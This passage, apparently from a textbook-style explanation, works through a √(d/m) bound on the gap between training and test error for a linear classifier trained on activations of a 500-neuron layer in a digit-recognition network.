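The 2019 digit experiment could meet this condition, because its 10,000 test images were new to the network. Suppose we trained a linear classifier on half of these images and tested it on the other half. For a layer of 500 neurons whose data span all 500 directions, √(d/m) is 0.32. If the data lay in a flat ten-dimensional slice of the layer, √(d/m) would be 0.045. This value limits only the difference between the classifier's training and test error rates. Both could still be high if the ten remaining directions did not distinguish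 the digits.
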